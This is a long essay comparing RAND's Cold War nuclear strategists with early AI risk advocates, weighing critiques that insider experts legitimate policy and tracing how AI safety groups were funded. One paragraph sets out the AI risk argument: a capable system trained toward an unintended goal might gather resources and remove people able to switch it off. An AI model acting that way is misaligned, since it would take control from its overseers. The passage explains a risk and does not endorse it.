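# AI Risk Advocates and Cold War Defense Intellectuals: Outsiders, Insiders and Independence

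## Who the defense intellectuals and the early AI risk advocates were

Defense intellectuals were civilians who developed theories during the Cold War about how many nuclear weapons the United States needed, where to put them, and how to keep anyone from using them. AI risk advocates are people who argue publicly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Both groups reasoned about a disaster that had never happened, and governments eventually listened to both. The best-known defense intellectuals made their careers at an institute that depended on Air Force money. The first AI risk advocates worked in small nonprofits and university institutes, at a time when hardly any company was trying to build the kind of AI they feared. This difference is central to the comparison because critics of the defense intellectuals charged that experts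 who depend on an institution end up justifying what it does.

### RAND and its people

The RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California, was the center of American nuclear strategy. General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wanted to keep the civilian scientists who had helped win it. In March 1946 Project RAND (short for "research and development") began work as a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company, under a contract to give the Air Force "independent objective analyses". The historian David Hounshell writes in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (1997) that within two years it had more than two hundred professionals. They included mathematicians, engineers, economists and psychologists.

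A conflict of interest soon ended the arrangement. Douglas sold aircraft to the Air Force, and its managers feared that housing the Air Force's advisers would hurt their bids. In May 1948 RAND became a separate nonprofit. The Ford Foundation gave it an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together supplied $1 million in operating capital, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. RAND was now independent of Douglas, but the Air Force paid for most of its work until 1962.

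How far the money secured agreement is harder to establish. RAND's staff often described it as a university without students, and they guarded their right to choose their own problems. In the early 1960s Congress pressed the Air Force to cut back on consultants, and Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force, tried to rein RAND in. RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, answered that the only alternative to giving RAND what it wanted was to close it down. By then the Air Force and RAND needed each other, and the Air Force gave way. Hounshell relates that Zuckert's deputy complained of negotiating "with a gun at our head".

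Many of the researchers also believed that they were saving the human race. Daniel Ellsberg, who joined RAND in the late 1950s and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, recalled that he and his colleague Alain Enthoven, both in their late twenties, didn't sign up for RAND's generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect it.

The standard description of the profession came from an outsider, Carol Cohn. In 1984 she attended a summer workshop on nuclear strategy for college teachers, then stayed for a year at the host university's center on defense technology and arms control. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn 1987) defines defense intellectuals as civilians who "move in and out of government", working sometimes as officials or consultants and sometimes at universities and think tanks. Cohn objected that their theories made American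 nuclear policy look justified, but she did not think them cynical and found many of them decent and likeable.

The careers of RAND's leading analysts fit her definition closely. Shortly before he became Secretary of Defense in 1961, Robert McNamara read a book on defense economics by Charles Hitch and Roland McKean of RAND. He then recruited Hitch, Enthoven and another RAND analyst, Henry Rowen, according to RAND's anniversary volume *Project AIR FORCE* (1996). Enthoven had already left RAND for the Pentagon in 1960, after four years of work on military strategy, as Time's *The Whizziest Kid* reported. Rowen went from the Pentagon to the Bureau of the Budget and then back to RAND as its president, a return that Time's *Top Hand at Rand* covered. Cohn observed a later generation at a university, so her evidence concerns the profession these men helped to create, and only indirectly the RAND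 of the 1950s.

### Deterrence, and why nobody could test it

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack. The think tank Defense Priorities distinguishes two ways to do this. Denial convinces the adversary that an attack would fail, and punishment convinces it that an attack would do it more harm than good. Denial works badly against nuclear weapons, since even a few that get through can destroy whole cities, so deterrence relied mainly on punishment. But a threat to punish works only if enough weapons survive the first strike to carry it out. If the Soviet Union could destroy American bombers on the ground, the United States would lose that threat, and in a crisis each side would have a reason to shoot first.

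RAND's most celebrated study was about this. In 1951 the Air Force asked for help choosing new overseas bases for its bombers. Its planners assumed they would have enough warning of a Soviet attack to launch first, so they expected a recommendation based on where the bombers could strike most effectively. Albert Wohlstetter's team at RAND instead asked which arrangement would leave enough bombers to hit back after a surprise attack. The team recommended keeping more of the force farther away or in the United States, protecting the bases, and refueling in the air. The Air Force resisted, but later followed the same logic when it put its Atlas missiles in underground silos. The ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability, became the core of deterrence theory.

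RAND tells this story with some pride, as an example of a customer getting an answer it did not want. That description is fair, but the dispute was about how to base a nuclear bomber force, so it is weak evidence on whether an Air Force contractor would have questioned the need for one.

Parts of the work could be tested. Engineers could measure how much blast a concrete shelter withstood or how far a radio signal carried. James Digby, an analyst and manager at RAND for forty years, credits the influence of RAND's recommendations to many detailed technical studies of this kind. He also concedes that analysts could learn only a limited amount about nuclear strategy from history. No experiment could test the central claim, that a particular force would keep a particular government from attacking. An early RAND study of bombing the Soviet Union compared more than 400,000 configurations of bombers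 and bombs, but its analysts repeatedly faced what they called the specification problem, the difficulty of knowing exactly what the calculation should maximize in a kind of war that had no precedent.

Beliefs about the adversary were easier to check, and one of the most important proved false. In 1958 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. A 1961 estimate put the number at four. Ellsberg later wrote that this disproved the premise of nearly all the classified studies he had read and worked on.

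Decades without nuclear war did not settle whether deterrence worked. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within ten years a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. The war never came. The economist Thomas Schelling (2005), one of the founders of deterrence theory, described the six decades without nuclear war in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, as a stunning achievement or, failing that, stunning good fortune.

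A little arithmetic shows how little the quiet years can prove. Suppose that one policy carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war each year, and another a one-in-a-hundred chance. The probability of sixty peaceful years is

$$0.999^{60} \approx 0.94 \quad \text{under the safer policy, and} \quad 0.99^{60} \approx 0.55 \quad \text{under the riskier one.}$$

The riskier policy is ten times as dangerous in any given year. But after sixty years of peace, someone who began with no idea which policy was in force should favor the safer one by only about 1.7 to 1.

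### What the AI risk advocates feared

Artificial intelligence is about as old as nuclear strategy, and RAND researchers did some of the early work on both. Six of the twenty chapters in the first scholarly book on AI, published in 1963, had already appeared as RAND research reports, according to RAND's *Our History*. People who feared that AI might end in disaster for everyone had no organization of their own until the 2000s.

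AI risk advocates fear that someone will build an AI system much better than people at planning, research and persuasion, and that it will pursue a goal its makers did not intend. Early writers mostly imagined that programmers would specify the goal badly. Developers now train their systems, adjusting them until their outputs score well, so advocates worry more that training will produce a goal nobody chose. Such a goal is a nuisance in a weak system. In a very capable one it could lead to human extinction, or to people permanently losing control of their future, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without people who can switch the system off. The argument does not assume that the system hates anyone. Advocates call dangers on this scale existential risks. Many of them also worry that a government or a small group could use such a system to seize power or build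 weapons.

The people who first worked on this problem full-time would have fitted into a few rooms. Much of the history of the Oxford group comes from Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a long-serving member's account that is candid about being partial. The main organizations, in order of founding, were these:

- 2000: the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, then came to think that such systems could be dangerous. From about 2005 the institute worked on that danger, chiefly on how to design an AI whose goals would stay friendly to people. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. It took its present name in 2013.
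- 2005: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides the director and worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a major subject around 2011, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) carried the argument to a wide public. The staff peaked at about forty just before the pandemic. The institute closed in April 2024, after years of friction with the university's philosophy faculty.
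- 2012: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Its three founders, a philosopher, an astronomer and a software entrepreneur, all had other work, and its first executive director came from the Oxford institute's administration.
- 2014: the Future of Life Institute in the United States, which five volunteers started. It organized conferences in Puerto Rico (2015) and at Asilomar in California (2017) that brought AI researchers together with people worried about the technology, and it gave research grants.
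- 2016: the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a group of professors and students around the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which does technical research on machines that learn what people want. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a larger venture based at Cambridge, opened the same year to study AI's social effects as well as its risks.
- 2017: the Governance of AI Program, a team inside the Oxford institute that studied how governments and companies should handle the technology. It became an independent organization in 2021.

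RAND grew to more than two hundred professionals in under two years. The Oxford institute needed well over a decade to reach forty staff, and its early members took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. They still had the nuclear precedent in mind, and named two of their rooms after Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officers whom many people credit with preventing a nuclear war. They chose men who held back in a crisis rather than theorists of deterrence, which may be significant.

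### The companies, and the question of independence

The industry that these groups warned about was just beginning. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google, which bought it in 2014, now calls it Google DeepMind. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, and seven of its former employees founded Anthropic in 2021. These three are the leading frontier companies, which build the most capable AI models. Their founders and the advocates knew one another early. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke at the Oxford institute's first conference on AI in January 2011, where an early manuscript of Bostrom's book circulated.

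*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic drew most of its first employees from the AI safety community, the researchers and policy specialists who work on AI risks. The company now has more than 5,000 employees and went public in November 2026. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute observed that leading AI companies and government agencies now work on topics that were once studied at the edge of one philosophy department. The facts support this claim, though the institute had reason to describe its own legacy generously.

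The charge against the nuclear strategists could be true of AI risk advocates at one time and not another, because they began outside the industry they warned about and many now work inside it. A person can form a belief with nothing to gain from it and later take a job that gives them something to lose by acting on some of its implications.

Independence matters so much here because there is no track record to judge by. People can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, whoever pays the forecaster, but they can't do the same for theories of how to prevent nuclear war or estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone. Extinction makes this harder still, since no one would be left to record that the pessimists were right. Researchers can test today's AI systems for bad behavior, much as RAND's engineers could test a shelter, but such tests fall well short of reproducing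 a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. Readers can examine the arguments, but few have the training to check them, and some of the evidence was secret in the nuclear case and is held inside companies in the case of AI. So readers reasonably fall back on asking who is speaking and what the speaker stands to gain.

An expert's statement is evidence for a claim to the extent that the expert is more likely to make it if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an adviser would call a weapons program necessary 90% of the time if it were, and 30% of the time if it were not. The adviser's approval should then triple a reader's odds that the program is necessary. If the adviser's livelihood depends on the program and the second figure rises to 80%, the same approval should raise those odds by only about an eighth, though the program may still be necessary. Working outside the industry removes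 one source of bias but leaves others, such as loyalty to a cause or a circle of friends who all believe the same thing.

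## The charge that insider experts legitimate policy

Carol Cohn's study of the defense intellectuals is the best-known account of how experts come to justify the institutions they serve. Cohn focused mainly on language and wrote little about money. She asked how decent people could spend their working days planning for the deaths of millions, and she came to think that their vocabulary was a large part of the answer. Other critics put more emphasis on careers and access to power, or on how little governments listened to strategists. People often treat these criticisms as one, although some could be true and others false.

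### Cohn's year among the strategists

Cohn was one of forty-eight college teachers at the 1984 workshop, ten of them women. For two weeks she listened to lecturers discuss nuclear war without apparent horror. She spent the following year as a participant observer, a researcher who joins the group she is studying. She went to lectures, talked with analysts, and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

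Cohn noticed the euphemisms first. A "clean bomb" released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. A "countervalue attack" meant destroying cities. A "surgically clean" strike would supposedly destroy the other side's weapons and little else, though she cites government estimates of 2 million to 50 million deaths from such a strike. She also heard a great deal of sexual imagery, which gave the article its title, but she warned against inferring individual strategists' motives from it, because it came from a wider culture. She cared more about what the imagery allowed people to do.

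Then she learned to speak the language and enjoyed it. The acronyms were quick and funny, and using them made her feel like an insider. The more conversations she had in this vocabulary, the less nuclear war frightened her, partly because decoding the terms took up attention she might otherwise have given to the war.

At one point she decided to ask her questions in plain English, to see whether a well-informed person could hold a serious conversation without the jargon. The men answered as though she were ignorant or simpleminded, and it did not seem to occur to them that she might have chosen to talk that way. She soon gave up. When she used terms such as "escalation dominance" and "subholocaust engagements", they drew her into long discussions, but she could no longer say some of what she wanted to say. Anyone who used the word "peace" sounded like an activist, and the nearest respectable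 term, "strategic stability", referred to a balance of weapons.

This was an experiment only in a loose sense. Cohn doesn't report how many conversations it covered, and people may have condescended to her partly because she was a newcomer or a woman in an almost entirely male group. Her sex alone can't explain why her reception changed when she switched to jargon, but she also knew more by then, so the vocabulary may not account for the whole change.

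Cohn thought the trouble went deeper than word choice. Strategists often judged whether a nuclear balance was stable by asking what a first strike would do to each side's missiles. Suppose it takes two warheads to destroy one enemy missile in its silo, and each missile carries $w$ warheads. Then

$$\frac{\text{enemy missiles destroyed}}{\text{missiles fired}} = \frac{w}{2}.$$

When each missile carries ten warheads, one missile can destroy five enemy missiles, so both sides have a reason to shoot first in a crisis. With single-warhead missiles, an attacker who fires all 1,000 of its missiles at an enemy with the same number destroys 500 and has none left. The columnist Charles Krauthammer used this kind of reasoning to conclude that, with single warheads, "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed." Cohn pointed out that the supposedly better-off country would have just been hit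 by about a thousand nuclear explosions.

The arithmetic is a good answer to the narrow question of whether striking first would disarm the enemy, and it gives a sensible reason to ban missiles with many warheads. But it is absurd as a description of who would be worse off after a nuclear war. Cohn worried that fluent speakers stopped noticing the difference between these two questions, because their calculations counted surviving weapons but not people.

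She noticed this happening to her. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn. She got excited about a new strategic argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first, and a day or two later was appalled that the moral argument had not seemed enough. Another time, she worked out that two rival arms control proposals shared assumptions she rejected, such as the permanent need for some nuclear deterrent. She thought this was a discovery until she realized she had known it before she arrived.

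However, she ended the year as a critic of American nuclear policy and wrote the most famous attack on the profession. She describes a change in what she paid attention to and which questions seemed natural, and it is unclear how much such a change would alter anyone's conclusions over a whole career.

Cohn ended by addressing opponents of nuclear weapons who hoped to gain influence by mastering the experts' language. She wrote that they were assuming strategic reasoning determined which weapons the government built, which she thought was mostly an illusion. She suggested that the language more often served as "an ideological curtain" that hid the real reasons for decisions. Near the start of the article she had written that the strategists' theory "informs and legitimates" American practice, but by the end she had largely dropped the claim that it informs practice. Her suggestion was tentative,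 and she still wanted to find out what part this kind of reasoning played in the thinking of those responsible for new weapons. She could learn how strategists talked from her year at a university center, but not why a president approved a missile.

### Five claims inside one charge

The charge against the defense intellectuals, which can be called the insider-legitimation critique, contains at least five claims:

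- **Dependence:** pay, or access to officials and secrets, gives experts a reason to reach conclusions that suit the institution.
- **Selection:** the institution hires and keeps people who already agree with it.
- **Socialization:** people who join come to think as their colleagues do.
- **Exclusion:** experts dismiss anyone who lacks their vocabulary or credentials, so objections from outside get no hearing.
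- **Legitimation:** the experts' theories make policies look justified when officials chose them for other reasons.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. A government can use the work of a scholar it has never paid to make its decisions look legitimate, so legitimation doesn't require dependence. Experts can also depend on government money and write agreeable reports that legitimate nothing because nobody reads them. Selection and socialization both produce groups of people who agree, but only socialization requires anyone to change their mind.

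Cohn draws on her own experience to argue for socialization and exclusion, and offers legitimation as a conjecture. Her only evidence for dependence is the comforts of the workshop: a large honorarium, luxurious rooms, a "Temporary Privilege Card" for the athletic facilities, and lunches beside prominent political figures. She describes these as part of the attraction of belonging, and does not claim that anyone changed a conclusion to keep them. She makes no real case for selection. She interviewed students at three stages of training, and comparing them might have helped to separate selection from socialization, since beginners who already thought like graduates would suggest selection. She does not report such a comparison.

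A generation earlier, the sociologist C. Wright Mills had made a version of the legitimation claim about the whole American leadership. *Drifting Quickly Toward World War III* (1958), a Harvard Crimson review of Mills's book *The Causes of World War Three*, describes the book's "military metaphysic" as the justification for having a military establishment and its "crackpot realism" as the justification for preserving it. Mills thought that total war had become an absurd means of policy and that leaders in both Washington and Moscow refused to see this.

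Mills blamed intellectuals mainly for doing nothing. In a passage reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *A great sociologist explains the logic of our wars* (2015), he wrote that elites could act on crackpot realism partly because of "the inactionary posture of intellectuals, scientists, and other cultural workmen". This criticism applies as much to people far from the Pentagon as to those inside it. Mills may also have overestimated the military. *The Causes of World War III: Thirty years later*, a retrospective in *Sociological Forum*, concluded that he and other critics had exaggerated its power in American society and underrated civilian forces.

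The political theorist Philip Green criticized deterrence theory itself. In *Deadly Logic* (1966), he argued that game theory and systems analysis gave a scientific appearance to political and moral assumptions about the Soviet Union and acceptable risk. If he was right, deterrence theory was well suited to legitimating policy, since it made a contestable choice look like a technical result. Ohio State University Press issued the book as a publication of a national security program, so critics were not completely excluded and could get a hearing from at least some of the people they criticized.

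The linguist Noam Chomsky made the fullest argument about self-interest in *The Responsibility of Intellectuals* (1967), which was mostly about the Vietnam War but included nuclear strategists among its targets. He observed that intellectuals had lost interest in transforming society at about the time they gained a prominent role in running it, and that commentators who welcomed this new consensus did not mention how well it served the people who shared it. His claim was about a class of people whose view of what society needed included a large role for themselves, and he did not try to show that any particular expert had slanted an opinion for money.

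Chomsky also argued that critics who rejected the Vietnam War on principle were excluded from serious debate. He drew on McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. Bundy wrote in 1967 that the serious argument about Vietnam "turns on tactics, not fundamentals", though there were "wild men in the wings". Chomsky thought that commentators made the same distinction, accepting critics as "responsible" if they said the war was going badly but dismissing them as "hysterical" or emotional if they denied that the United States had any right to fight it.

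Chomsky's example from nuclear strategy was Herman Kahn, the RAND analyst who wrote *On Thermonuclear War*. Kahn had suggested that the United States should probably keep civil defense spending below $5 billion a year to avoid provoking the Soviet Union. Chomsky asked why the limit should not be $50 billion, or $5. He wrote that Kahn had supplied terminology and "a facade of rationality" but no testable theory.

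Cohn, Green and Chomsky looked mainly at what strategists said and wrote, while the historian Bruce Kuklick, in *Blind Oracles* (2006), looked at what officials did with it. Kuklick describes how Walt Rostow, an economist whom Kennedy put in charge of policy planning at the State Department at the end of 1961, wrote a long paper setting out a national security doctrine for the United States. Robert McNamara's staff at the Pentagon said it should be thrown away. Bundy's deputy called it "bean soup", and Bundy objected to the idea that a strategy could exist apart from the decisions of the president and his advisers.

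Kuklick found that the people who made decisions cared least about scientific ideas of any kind. Many brilliant thinkers played a minor part, at best supplying a rationale for policies that officials had adopted for political reasons. This finding is the best historical support for Cohn's conjecture about the curtain, but it also means the strategists mattered less than their critics supposed. Rostow's colleagues didn't want his doctrine even as an excuse. RAND's study of bomber bases is an exception, since the Air Force eventually followed its reasoning.

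### The missile gap

The missile gap is a harder test of the five claims because the strategists relied on a belief that could be checked by satellite. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the first two artificial satellites. American intelligence concluded that the Soviet missile program had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort. An internal history, CIA (1975), dates the controversy from that estimate and says the central problem was an "information gap of major proportions", which closed only in late 1961.

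Until then each service filled the gap in its own way. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (May 1961) lists what the agencies had predicted a year earlier. A September 1961 memo in the State Department's published records gives the joint estimate from that June and describes it as probably too high. Evidence from the satellites then forced a sharp revision in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the formal estimate of September 21, 1961.

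| Estimate | Made in | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 1960 | 50 |
| CIA | 1960 | 150 |
| Air Force | 1960 | 200 |
| Joint estimate | June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate | September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent | September 1961 | about 50 |

Some people were more frightened than even these figures suggest. Daniel Ellsberg, in an interview with The Real News Network, recalled hearing that the head of the Strategic Air Command believed in August 1961 that the Soviet Union had 1,000 ICBMs. He said his colleagues at RAND assumed that the United States was badly outnumbered, and that Soviet leaders were like Hitler with nuclear weapons and would do anything to be able to destroy or blackmail their rival. They dismissed President Eisenhower, who doubted the gap, as a doddering old man who played golf.

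At the Pentagon, Ellsberg heard the figure of four missiles through what he called a security lapse. The American Prospect (1994) gives the same number and places all four at the Plesetsk test site. The formal September estimate was less definite, with a range of 10 to 25 launchers. The low end allowed for a token salvo from "a few launchers", and the high end for sites the satellites had missed. Four is therefore better read as a count of missiles in place than as the agencies' official judgment. The difference hardly matters for the critique, because even 25 missiles could not have disarmed the United States.

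The evidence supports the dependence claim, but only indirectly. The more a service's budget stood to gain from a high estimate of Soviet missiles, the higher its estimate was. The Air Force would own most of the American missiles built in reply, and it predicted four times as many Soviet missiles as the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money. It kept arguing for a higher number even after the satellite evidence came in. RAND's analysts, whose main customer was the Air Force, shared its alarm. But they depended on others for their facts. Only a handful of people at RAND had clearance for the satellite program, and Ellsberg could not tell the rest what he had heard. With the same information, they might have believed the same thing whoever was paying them.

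RAND's analysts thought the Army and Navy were deliberately lowering their estimates to hold down the Air Force's missile budget, and Ellsberg heard the word "treasonous" used. This was an argument from origin, which judges a belief by how someone came to hold it. It was plausible, since the Army and Navy did have an interest in a low figure, but their estimates were much closer to the truth than the Air Force's. The analysts used the Army and Navy's conflict of interest as a reason to ignore good evidence, and gave less thought to that of the Air Force, which was their customer.

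The socialization claim would also predict that reaction. A group that regards a low estimate as disloyal and a skeptical president as senile has stopped treating the number as an open question. Exclusion took an unusual form because official secrecy shut out most of RAND as well as the public. The episode provides no evidence about selection.

The legitimation charge is the best supported, because the missile gap comes close to a natural experiment. If officials were building missiles because of the gap, they should have reconsidered when it disappeared. According to Ellsberg, officials from several agencies reviewed the new intelligence and decided that the planned American force was still adequate, but nobody asked whether it might be too large. McNamara reportedly said that he could not justify more than about 400 missiles, but that going below 1,000 would get him impeached. The United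 States chose 1,000. By that autumn a senior Pentagon official had publicly acknowledged American superiority, so the gap could no longer justify the buildup either in public or in secret.

Part of this has an innocent explanation. The September estimate predicted that the Soviet Union would have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 and could then add 100 or even 150 a year. A cautious planner could have kept building because of that forecast. The remark attributed to McNamara is harder to explain away, since it gives a number for political survival that is two and a half times the number for military need. It should count as good evidence about a single program but not as proof, because it comes from Ellsberg's memory decades later, after he had become one of the country's best-known opponents of nuclear weapons.

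Ellsberg reached a harsher conclusion in *The Doomsday Machine*, where he calls the public rationale for American nuclear forces "a deliberate deception". He argues that the forces were meant to limit Soviet retaliation after an American first strike, which made threats to use nuclear weapons in regional wars more believable, and that deterring a surprise attack was never their main purpose.

All five claims could be true even if no one lied. Ellsberg, who had passed up RAND's pension plan, was plainly sincere. But an institution that wants believers will naturally hire sincere ones, so his sincerity does not rule out selection. People persuaded by their colleagues are also sincere, and an official can use an honest analyst's report as cover without telling the analyst. Even a financial interest usually works by making one conclusion feel more reasonable, and the person affected may not notice.

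Most of the critique of insider experts holds even if everyone's motives were good. Henry Kissinger missed this when he complained, at the end of a televised debate on Vietnam, that critics questioned American policymakers' motives and not their judgment. Chomsky replied, fairly, that explaining governments by their unstated motives was Kissinger's profession.

### Objections to the critique

Paul Musgrave, a political scientist who teaches a course on nuclear weapons in Doha, objects sympathetically in *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran* (2026) that Cohn's evidence is very thin. He calls her article "one person's experience of one sliver of nuclear life" and notes that it is an American's account of other Americans. Soviet or Pakistani strategists may have talked quite differently.

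Cohn's thinking shifted even though she arrived as an opponent, knew what she was looking for and tried hard to resist it. Her experience shows that socialization can happen, but not how often. It also doesn't establish that insider experts legitimate policy, which would require evidence from the places where officials made decisions.

Musgrave also disagrees with her about the cause. He thinks people change because they want to belong to the group, and their language changes as a result. Plainer words would help if the language did the damage, but a wish to belong would influence people in any close community with something to offer its members. Musgrave suspects that people who campaign to abolish nuclear weapons may discipline one another's speech similarly, for what he considers a better cause. On his account, working outside the defense establishment would not protect people from socialization.

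Defenders of the strategists can also point to arms control. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961, and members of their academic circle later went into government. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons, one of which severely restricted missile defenses. Strategists who only wanted to justify the Pentagon's wishes would be unlikely to spend years designing limits on it.

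Cohn's answer was that the arms control proposals she heard at the center aimed at "managing" the arms race and assumed it was permanent, so the choice was always between good and bad nuclear weapons and never about whether to have them. That seems right about what the strategists left out, but it is too broad to defend the whole critique. If building weapons and limiting them both count as legitimation, a strategist could refute the charge only by calling for abolition, and the claim becomes nearly impossible to test. It is better to concede that arms control counts against the strong form of the dependence claim and keep the more modest point that the profession rarely debated its basic assumptions.

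The last objection is that a convenient theory may still be true. Officials who wanted missiles for the sake of jobs and votes would have found a correct theory of deterrence at least as useful as a mistaken one. Chomsky conceded that the experts he attacked could conceivably solve society's problems without radical change, as they said. But he wrote that in that case "an argument is in order, and skepticism is justified when none appears."

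The critique seems to justify giving less weight to agreement among strategists, but it gives readers no reason to think that deterrence fails. Critics who draw that conclusion from it repeat the mistake RAND made about the Army and Navy.

### How the critique stands now

Cohn's article is now a standard text in the field she attacked. Colleen Larkin, a researcher on technology and international security, first read it in 2016 in a nuclear politics class at Wellesley, a women's college, and took its account of the language barrier partly as a dare. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, Larkin (2025) writes that scholars of nuclear politics love the article, assign it, and rave about how their students respond. They have been slower to adopt the approach it recommends. Research on how language and culture shape nuclear strategy remains marginal, and the leading journals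 publish little of it. Most American scholars still take the principles of deterrence as given.

Larkin faces a milder form of exclusion than Cohn did. Nobody treats her as simpleminded, but she often finds herself "bending over backwards" to justify her research. The institute that published her essay also published an early version of Cohn's paper in the 1980s. The profession can evidently accept and admire its critics without changing much.

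Larkin describes being socialized too, although she had already read the warning about it. The jargon stopped bothering her. She has caught herself getting frustrated when newcomers recoil from it and fall silent in discussions, and she attributes her disdain to her own "indoctrination". Unlike Cohn, she was also partly self-selected, because the subject fascinated her and she wanted to enter the field.

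She is kinder to the strategists than Cohn was. She estimates that the vast majority of people who work on nuclear weapons want to reduce the danger, and she no longer wonders how they can think as they do. She also recalls that the closest she has seen nuclear policy professionals come to a fistfight was in an argument over the morality of killing civilians in a "limited" nuclear exchange. Cohn had found that raising such questions marked a person as unprofessional, but at least some professionals now raise them with one another.

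Larkin takes the legitimation claim little further than Cohn did. She thinks scholars should still investigate, among other questions, how the strategists' language distorts decisions and whether it makes leaders more willing to use the weapons.

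## What counts as an outsider

Discussions of expert independence often place people on a scale from inside government to outside it. Lambeth (1990) placed American defense intellectuals on a similar scale in *Moscow's Defense Intellectuals*, an essay he wrote in 1970 as a doctoral student at Harvard and RAND published twenty years later. According to Lambeth, some had taken a direct part in policy, and a few had advised presidents. Others worked at institutes that depended on government contracts, where they kept "a measure of detachment from the bureaucracy". The rest had stayed at universities and avoided government altogether.

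Universities had close ties to the government. Friedman (1963), in *The Rand Corporation and Our Policy Makers*, repeated a Boston newspaper's figure of five thousand academics around Cambridge, Massachusetts, who consulted for the federal government. He also quoted an official report that federal money supported well over half of the research budgets of Harvard, Stanford, MIT and several other universities. A physicist at one of these universities might depend on the government for laboratory funding without having any say in policy.

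A single line can't describe that physicist, because the word "outsider" runs together at least four kinds of distance:

- Distance from decisions: how far a person is from choosing a policy, or from the people who choose it.
- Distance from money: how little a person's income, or an employer's budget, depends on the people under criticism.
- Distance from inside information: how much of the evidence a person cannot see because someone keeps it secret.
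- Distance from professional respect: how far the recognized experts on a subject are from taking a person seriously.

The same person can be close by one measure and far away by another. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons. No living scientist had more prestige, but the Army refused him a security clearance and he had no part in building the bomb. Leo Szilard, the physicist behind the letter, worked on the project and knew a great deal about it. In July 1945 he and about seventy colleagues petitioned the government to use the bomb on Japan only if Japan had first refused to surrender. Szilard had money, information and respect, but he had no part in the decision, and the petition did not change it.

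An outsider is also always outside a particular institution. RAND depended on the Air Force but not the Navy, and during the missile gap debate its analysts had little trouble seeing the Navy's conflict of interest.

Each part of the insider-legitimation critique concerns a different kind of distance. The dependence claim is about money and access, so an expert's unpopularity doesn't affect it. The exclusion claim is mainly about respect. Legitimation may even work better when the expert seems distant from the official, because an expert who looks independent provides more cover than a paid spokesman does. RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, told Congress that RAND had to become independent of the aircraft industry because otherwise nobody would think it "completely objective and unbiased, whether or not it was". Friedman also quotes an Air Force spokesman who counted among RAND's achievements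 its "prestige type support for favored Air Force proposals" before Congress and the Defense Department. This is unusually direct evidence of legitimation because it comes from RAND's customer. It shows how the Air Force used RAND's work, but not whether anyone at RAND had slanted it.

### The early advocates and their donors

The Singularity Institute started in 2000 with money from two private donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins, and a plan to build an advanced AI itself. If the plan had worked, Eliezer Yudkowsky would have been making the decisions. Even after the institute shifted its focus to the dangers of AI, some of its supporters hoped for years that it would be the one to build advanced AI.

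So the early advocates were unusual outsiders to decisions. They had no influence over any company, but there were hardly any companies to influence, and most advocates did not oppose the technology. Many were transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome disease, aging and other human limits, and they expected enormous benefits from a well-designed AI. In this respect they were more like RAND's analysts, who wanted a safer nuclear force, than like Carol Cohn, who rejected the idea that countries would always need one.

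Their money came mostly from people who had grown rich on technology. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped start and fund the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the institute ran from 2006 to 2012. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype, helped found both the Cambridge center and the Future of Life Institute. Both men also invested in DeepMind, so a few donors had a stake in the new industry almost from its beginning.

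Donors gave larger sums after 2014. In January 2015 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI at the end of that year, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. That summer the institute awarded about $7 million, some of it from another funder, to 37 research teams.

The other funder was Open Philanthropy, which grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to start Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley. The same year it gave MIRI, as the Singularity Institute was now called, only $500,000, because it had strong reservations about the institute's research. It later became more supportive of MIRI, giving it two-year grants of about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in April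 2020, the latter then the largest MIRI had received. It also gave the Oxford institute more than £13 million over three years from 2018.

These amounts were still small compared with the strategists' budgets. RAND earned about $3.5 million in 1948, according to Friedman, or roughly $38 million in 2020 dollars. MIRI's record grant came to less than $4 million a year.

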